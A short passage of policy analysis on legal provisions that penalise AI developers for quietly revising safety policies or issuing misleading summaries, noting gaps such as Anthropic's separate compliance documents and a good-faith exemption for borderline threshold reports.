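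These provisions make quiet revisions and misleading summaries riskier, but they have gaps. Anthropic says it handles such laws in separate compliance documents, so the duty to justify changes may not apply to the thresholds in its better-known policy. The ban on misleading statements also exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that reports "not yet by a factor of 2" on an estimate of 1.97 could probably rely on that exemption.
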